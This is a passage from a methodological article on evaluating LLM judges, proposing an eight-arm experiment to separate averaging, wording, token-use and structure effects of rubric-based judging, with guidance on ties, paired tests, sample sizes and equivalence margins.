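The first column is not directly comparable with the other two, because it measures agreement with the experts' overall scores, while the others measure agreement with their verdicts on each criterion. The captions suggest that the last two columns use individual yes-or-no verdicts, which would put a low ceiling on tau. The judges' scores were probability-weighted averages, so they rarely tied, while the experts' yes-or-no answers often did. If the experts said yes 80% of the time, even a judge that scored every "yes" above every "no" would reach only √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.57. With five equally common overall scores, the ceiling would be 0.89. Given these ceilings, GPT-4o's 0.464 could be the better result.

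The difference between the last two columns is more reliable because both use the same criteria, number of verdicts and yardstick. The judges leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered everything in one call. Pan and colleagues also found that separate calls helped judges without built-in reasoning, but Rao and Callison-Burch found almost no benefit for newer judges that reason before answering.

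On student essays, the result depended on the assignment. When GPT-4o scored each criterion in a separate call, it matched human scores better on four of five criteria than on the overall score for one assignment. For two other assignments, it did worse on every criterion than on the overall score. The overall prompt included at least ten scored examples and the criterion prompts included none, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition either. The figures are also for single criteria, and an average of several could be more accurate than any one of them.

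Scoring responses by the share of criteria they meet has a problem that a better judge wouldn't solve. When Huynh and colleagues ranked the 250 responses by the share of criteria that experts had marked "yes", the ranking matched the same experts' overall scores with a tau of only 0.534. Ties and inconsistency probably explain some of the gap. But people also care more about some instructions than others, and a plain share of criteria met doesn't reflect that, even when every verdict is correct.

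## An experiment that separates the explanations

No published study of decomposed judging has enough controls to measure how much each cause contributes to a rubric's gain or loss. A study that did would run every control with the same judge on the same answers. For a rubric with m criteria, it would need eight versions of the judging procedure, or arms.

| Arm | What the judge does with each answer | Calls |
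|---|---|---|
| Single call | gives one holistic score | 1 |
| Repeats | answers the same holistic question m times | m |
| Long call | gives one holistic score, using as many tokens as all the real criteria together | 1 |
| Paraphrases | answers m rewordings of the holistic question | m |
| Arbitrary criteria | scores m things that have nothing to do with quality | m |
| Borrowed criteria | scores m criteria written for other questions | m |
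| Real criteria | scores the m real criteria, one per call | m |
| Joint criteria | scores the m real criteria in one call | 1 |

With eight criteria, that makes 43 calls per answer. Each explanation then has its own comparison.

| Difference in accuracy | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Repeats minus single call | averaging, including broken ties |
| Long call minus single call | token use |
| Paraphrases minus repeats | wording variety |
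| Real criteria minus paraphrases | structure gain |
| Real criteria minus borrowed criteria | the fit between criteria and question |
| Arbitrary criteria minus repeats | what the judge loses when the questions ignore quality |
| Real criteria minus joint criteria | a separate call for each criterion |
| Joint criteria minus long call | structure gain within a single call |

The real criteria and the paraphrases use the same number of calls but may use different numbers of tokens. If the real criteria use more, researchers can ask for longer reasoning in each paraphrase call until the totals are about equal.

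A ninth arm is worth adding when the criteria contain information that the question doesn't. In this arm, the judge reads all the real criteria but scores the answer as a whole, m times. Comparing it with the real-criteria arm shows how much scoring each criterion separately adds beyond knowing the criteria.

### Dividing the gain

In the error model's worked example, the true gap is 0.5, the shared error is 0.6 and the per-call noise is 1.2. A single call reaches 64.5% accuracy and eight repeats reach 75.2%. Suppose eight real criteria reduce the shared error to 0.4 and change nothing else. Their accuracy is

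Φ( 0.5 / √(0.4² + 1.2²/8) ) = Φ(0.857) = 80.4%

The rubric therefore gains 15.9 points over a single call. Averaging accounts for 10.7 of those points and structure for about 5.3 (the parts don't sum to 15.9 because of rounding).

The 5.3 points may include a gain from varied wording, since each of the eight criteria is worded differently. In the earlier version of this example, where the question's wording caused some of the shared error, eight paraphrases reached 78.5%. Measured against paraphrases, the structure gain is only 1.9 points.

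The split also depends on which change comes first. The next table adds a case in which the judge gives just one score, with the criteria's lower shared error. (The differences come from unrounded figures.)

| | One score | Eight scores | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic question | 64.5% | 75.2% | 10.7 |
| Real criteria | 65.4% | 80.4% | 15.1 |
| Gain from criteria | 0.8 | 5.3 | |

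If the criteria are added first, they account for 0.8 points of the gain and averaging accounts for 15.1. The criteria lower the shared error, but with only one score, noise hides most of that benefit. Both orders are valid, but a team deciding how to use eight calls should use the 5.3 points as the value of the criteria, because its alternative to scoring them is eight repeats.

Real data can show the opposite pattern. The one-sentence criterion that Lail and Markham added to GPT-5.4's prompt raised the score by 3.0 points with one call and 2.1 with eight. On mathematics questions, the gain fell from 12.0 points to 4.3. On questions about following precise instructions, the criterion lowered the score by 1.9 points with one call and raised it by 4.1 with eight. These two categories each have fewer than 200 questions, so the contrast between them could be noise.

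### Why one value of m is not enough

Two rubrics can have the same accuracy at eight scores for different reasons. For example, one might halve the variance of the per-call noise, while the other leaves the noise unchanged and reduces the shared error from 0.6 to 0.52.

| Scores averaged | 1 | 8 | 16 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic repeats | 64.5% | 75.2% | 77.2% | 79.8% |
| Rubric with less noise | 68.5% | 77.2% | 78.4% | 79.8% |
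| Rubric with less shared error | 64.9% | 77.2% | 79.8% | 83.2% |

An experiment with m = 8 would show the same 2-point structure gain for both rubrics. But the less noisy rubric only saves calls, because the holistic question would eventually be just as accurate with more repeats. The other rubric, with 16 scores, is as accurate as the holistic question would be with unlimited repeats.

Drawing the whole curve takes little extra work. Researchers can collect 16 scores per answer in each arm, then estimate accuracy for smaller m by averaging random subsets. To get 16 scores from a rubric of eight criteria, they must either score each criterion twice or write eight more. They should report which they did, because a second score on a criterion may repeat the first score's mistake.

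### What to hold fixed

Every arm should use the same version of the same judge model, with calls from all the arms mixed in random order. Lail and Markham warn that a provider can change the deployment behind an API without telling customers. If one arm runs a week after another, such a change could look like an effect of the criteria.

At temperature 0, paraphrases can look better than repeats only because the repeats hardly vary, which leaves little to average. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) sent identical prompts five times to each of its judges. Agreement between the runs, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.89 near temperature 0 and 0.39 at 0.7.

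*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) compared repeating a prompt with rewording it for 25 judges on 880 items. On average, rewording reduced a judge's agreement with itself by 3 to 18 percentage points more than repetition did, depending on the task. In the most extreme case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a summary the same coherence rating only 67% of the time when the wording changed, but every time the prompt was repeated, so averaging its repeated ratings would not change the score. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so they show that paraphrases add variation, but not that averaging across paraphrases makes ratings more accurate.

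All the arms need the same reference answers and source documents. If experts wrote the criteria after studying each question, the criteria contain some of the experts' knowledge, so the ninth arm becomes essential.

The holistic question should use the same scale as the criteria, such as 1 to 5, and the researchers should average the scores with equal weights in every arm. They can apply other combining rules to the saved scores later without making new calls.

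The judge should also see answers the same way in every arm, either one at a time or in pairs. In *DramaGrow*, Zhang and Su (2026) tested judges on 114 pairs of machine-written drama scripts where at least four of five people preferred the same version. A judge that scored scripts one at a time matched the people's choice 54% to 56% of the time, with or without a rubric. The same model reached 85.1% when it saw both scripts and had to choose. If a study changed the format along with the criteria, researchers could easily attribute that difference to the rubric.

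Arms that compare pairs also need to show the judge each pair in both orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because the right answer always came first, which made a judge that always answered "A" look perfect.

**Access to labels.** Researchers who use labelled answers to choose the best eight of 20 criteria should use the same answers to choose the best of 20 holistic prompts, then test both on new questions. If they use labelled answers to fit weights for the criteria, they should also use those answers to choose the holistic prompt.

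### How dropping ties can reverse a result

Leaving out ties favors the arm that ties most often, because ties tend to occur on hard questions. Lail and Markham's figures for GPT-5.4 show how large the effect can be.

| GPT-5.4 | Ties count as errors | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.7% | 71.7 / 79.6 = 90.1% |
| Eight calls | 81.5% | 81.5 / 95.5 = 85.3% |

With the same scores, eight calls beat a single call by 9.8 points when ties count as errors and lose by 4.8 when ties are left out. Leaving ties out excludes 20.4% of the questions for the single call but only 4.5% for the eight calls. A fairer rule gives partial credit, such as half a point when two answers share the top score and one of them is right. Counting ties as errors is still useful as a second result, because a gain that appears only under that rule probably comes from a finer scale.

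Subasic and colleagues' results have a less obvious version of the problem. They combined scores from five paraphrases in several ways and measured how well the combined scores correlated with human scores on three datasets. Their "plurality" rule returns a score only when more than half of the paraphrases agree.

| Dataset | Average of five | Plurality only | Plurality, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|
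| Upheld | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

They recommend plurality because it has the highest correlations. But plurality presumably leaves out the items on which the paraphrases disagreed, which are likely to be the hard ones. When the missing scores are filled in with the average, the combined rule does worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets.

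The definition of a tie also affects measured accuracy. Zhang and Su counted two scripts as tied if their scores differed by no more than a set threshold, and counted ties as errors. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 cut accuracy from 71.6% to 37.1% for their plain rubric and from 71.9% to 34.8% for their structured rubric, which reversed which rubric was more accurate. Researchers should fix the threshold before they see the results.

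Failed calls raise the same issue as ties. Zhang and Su count them as errors, so every arm has the same number of items. In Lail and Markham's study, content filters blocked slightly different questions in each arm, so they recalculated accuracy on the 1,710 questions that four of their main runs had all completed. No main result changed by more than 0.2 points.

### Paired tests

Every arm judges the same items, so researchers can use the kind of paired test described earlier. The usual one is McNemar's test. Suppose the real criteria and the repeats differ in correctness on 195 of 1,300 items, with the criteria right on 117 and the repeats right on 78. The criteria lead by 39 items, or 3 points, and

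z = (117 − 78) / √195 = 2.8

which is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.005). The test needs each arm to be simply right or wrong. With partial credit for ties, researchers can resample the items instead: they draw items at random with replacement, recalculate the difference between the arms, and repeat this thousands of times to get a confidence interval.

Resampling has to keep all the judgments from one question together. Zhang's experiment had two candidate answers per question, so Zhang compared the prompts on the 200 questions in each dataset. Treating the 400 judgments as independent would have exaggerated the evidence.

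Resampling can mislead when two methods differ on very few items. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 did better with candidate splitting than with the holistic prompt on four questions and worse on none. The resampled confidence interval excluded zero, but an exact sign test gave p = 0.125, the chance that four coin flips all land the same way. With so few disagreements, the exact test is safer to rely on.

Zhang and Su ran each arm three times and resampled the runs as well as the scripts. Resampling the scripts alone would not have measured how much an arm's accuracy changes when the judge runs again. On the same 114 pairs, their judge without a rubric scored 50.0% in its lowest run and 64.0% in its highest. All six runs with the two rubrics scored between those figures, so a single run of each arm could have ranked the judge without a rubric first or last.

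Several judges from one company don't count as independent evidence either. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their judges by the company that trained them, the effect of rewording was clearly above their threshold for practical importance on two of the four tasks. If they had treated all 25 judges as independent, the effect would have been above the threshold on all four.

### How many items

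To detect a difference of δ when two arms differ in correctness on a share D of the items, a study needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / δ²

items. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a 3-point difference and 15% disagreement, n = 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.0009, or about 1,300 items.

If each arm scored different items, detecting a 3-point difference would require about 3,100 items per arm, assuming accuracies of 75% and 78%. Having both arms score the same items reduces the number needed, but by less when the arms disagree more often. If they disagree on 25% of items, the study would need about 2,200, so it makes sense to measure the disagreement rate in a small pilot.

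With 15% disagreement, detecting the worked example's 5.3-point structure gain over repeats takes about 420 items, while detecting its 1.9-point structure gain over paraphrases takes more than 3,200.

Running all eight arms on 1,300 pairs of answers takes 111,800 judge calls, which would cost about $180 at the prices and token counts in the earlier budget example. Writing eight criteria for each of 1,300 questions and having people label the answers would cost far more.

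### When no difference means equality

A non-significant difference does not show that two arms are equally accurate. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) provides an example from code writing. One prompt told a very small model to follow the philosopher Karl Popper and try hard to refute its own programs. A second kept only the section headings of that prompt, and a placebo of similar length gave general programming advice. The table shows how many of 164 problems the model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

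| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No added instructions | 34.8% |
| Placebo | 54.3% |
| Headings only | 56.7% |
| Full instructions | 56.7% |

The full instructions and the bare headings produced identical scores, but 12 problems were solved only with the full instructions and another 12 only with the bare headings. With 24 disagreements among 164 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −6 to +6 points, so the full instructions could be several points better or worse. İşcan reads the result as a failure to detect a difference, not as proof that there is none.

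To show that two arms are practically equal, researchers need to choose an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would ignore. The arms count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. With 1,300 items and 15% disagreement, the interval extends 1.8 points on either side of the observed difference. Suppose the margin is 3 points. If the criteria lead by 1 point, the interval runs from −0.8 to 2.8, and the arms are equivalent. If they lead by 1.5 points, it runs from −0.3 to 3.3, and the result is inconclusive because the arms are neither significantly different nor equivalent.

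Showing equivalence usually takes more items than detecting a difference of the same size. If the arms are equally accurate, reaching 80% power takes about 1,430 items for a margin of 3 points and about 3,200 for a margin of 2.

Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the smallest effect that each of their comparisons could reliably detect. In 36 of 87 cases, the observed effect was smaller than that, and they call those results uninformative rather than evidence of no effect. A study of rubrics could also report the smallest detectable effect for every pair of arms.

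### The closest published experiment

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) includes more of these arms than any other study I know of. Its judges decided whether proofs of competition mathematics problems were correct, and human experts had graded the same proofs.

Their main method makes 12 calls. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different prompt, such as one to check that the proof meets the conditions of every theorem it uses, or one to check that it proves exactly what the problem asks. The method accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are "correct". It raised the balanced accuracy of four open models by up to 9.1 points over their best ordinary prompt.

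Naik and colleagues then tested two of the models with the best single prompt repeated 12 times. They chose the number of votes needed after seeing the results, which favored the repeated prompt, but the varied prompts still did better. Merging all the prompts into one call did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

A single call at high reasoning effort was a stronger baseline. On 400 proofs, the varied prompts had higher balanced accuracy than this baseline for every open model tested except GPT-OSS-120B, even though the prompts had been developed using that model.

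These results are some of the best evidence that varied questions can beat repeats, but they don't isolate a structure gain. Naik and colleagues had a coding agent refine the specialised prompts and the voting rule for 30 rounds on 200 proofs with known grades, but they didn't run the same search for the repeated prompt. Those 200 proofs also come from one of the three test datasets. With every specialised prompt, the model still judges the whole proof, and some of the prompts differ mainly in strictness. The study has no paraphrase arm, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from varied wording. It also has no arbitrary or borrowed criteria, and it did not match the token budgets.

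Other studies cover smaller parts of the design. Subasic and colleagues averaged scores from five paraphrased prompts. Compared with the default prompts, this raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42 to 0.54, from 0.47 to 0.55 and from 0.49 to 0.54. They did not test five repeats of the same prompt, and they acknowledge that the gains may partly come from repeated judging. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) compares scoring criteria separately with scoring them together, and reports higher scores for separate calls, at a higher cost.

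### Reading the results

In this table, "match" means that the arms passed an equivalence test.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Repeats match real criteria | averaging produces the gain |
| Paraphrases match real criteria, but repeats fall short | wording variety produces the gain |
| The long call matches real criteria, but repeats fall short | longer reasoning fixes about as many errors as the criteria do |
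| Real criteria beat repeats, paraphrases and the long call | there is a structure gain |
| Arbitrary criteria match real criteria | the judge reports its overall impression whatever the question |
| Real criteria do worse than the single call | the criteria or the combining rule are harmful |
| All the arms score about the same | the test is too easy, or the judge's errors are the same in every arm |

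İşcan's results with a much stronger model illustrate the last row. The model solved between 95.1% and 96.9% of the problems with each of the four prompts, which left almost no room for any prompt to help.

Repeats can fail to help even when there is plenty of room for improvement. *FUSE* (2026) cites a finding by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that asking a strong verifier five times usually works no better than asking it once. The paper argues that this happens because averaging turns a random verifier into a fixed one with the same balanced accuracy. This can't be a general rule for choosing between answers, because averaging raises accuracy in the worked example, and the paper notes that balanced accuracy doesn't determine how often a verifier picks the best answer. If repeats add nothing in an experiment, researchers should first check whether the judge's scores vary at all. If the scores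 don't vary, a gain from the criteria could still come from a finer scale or from varied wording.

Most real results will probably be mixed. Suppose the single call scores 64.5%, repeated calls 75.2%, the long call 77.2% and the real criteria 80.4%. Repeated calls gain 10.7 points and the long call gains 12.7, which together exceed the 15.9 points gained with the real criteria. The two gains overlap because both methods remove noise, so researchers can't subtract both from 15.9 and attribute the rest to structure. The criteria do beat the better of the two controls by 3.2 points. To test whether combining longer reasoning with averaging would close that gap, researchers would need another arm that splits the token budget between a few fairly long holistic calls.

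The ranking of the arms can also vary by question type. Zhang's holistic prompt beat candidate splitting on incomplete answers and lost to it on common misconceptions. Pooling such datasets could hide both effects by producing an average difference near zero. Researchers should decide in advance which categories to report separately and ensure each has enough items. With 200 items and 15% disagreement, only differences of about 8 points or more can be reliably detected within a category.
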